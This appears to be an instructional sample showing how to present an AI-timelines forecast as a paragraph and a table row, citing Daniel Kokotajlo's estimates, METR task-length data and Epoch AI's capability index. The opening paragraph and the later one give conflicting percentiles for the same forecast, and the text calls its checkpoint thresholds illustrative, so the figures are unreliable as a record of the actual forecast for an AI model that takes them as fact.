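In early 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated when AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks if nobody deliberately slowed development. He gave a 28% chance that this would happen by January 2029, a 50% chance that it would happen by the end of 2030, and a 24% chance that it would take until after January 2037.

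A paragraph has room for the trend, the limits and a checkpoint:

METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. In March 2023, the best systems had a 50% success rate on tasks that took people about 4 minutes. By February 2026, they had the same success rate on tasks that took about 12 hours. In early 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2030, a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027, and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. He was much surer that companies would eventually build such AI than about the year. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. It doesn't cover physical work, which may change later. Leading models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests.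 A gain of 20 points over the next year would be a reason to expect the milestone sooner, and a gain of 8 a reason to expect it later.

The assumption about slowdowns is an addition, since Kokotajlo's group didn't settle that question until August. The two thresholds in the checkpoint are illustrative. The paragraph uses METR's measure for the trend because it is easy to picture. But the measure would make a poor checkpoint after one year, because the uncertainty about its starting value is larger than the gap that would open between a fast and a slow trend.

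As a table row, the same forecast is:

| Milestone | Assumes | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Date of forecast | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No deliberate slowdown | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 | Early 2026 | Gain on Epoch AI's index by early 2027 |

When the forecast changes, the forecaster should add a new row below this one and leave the old numbers in place.
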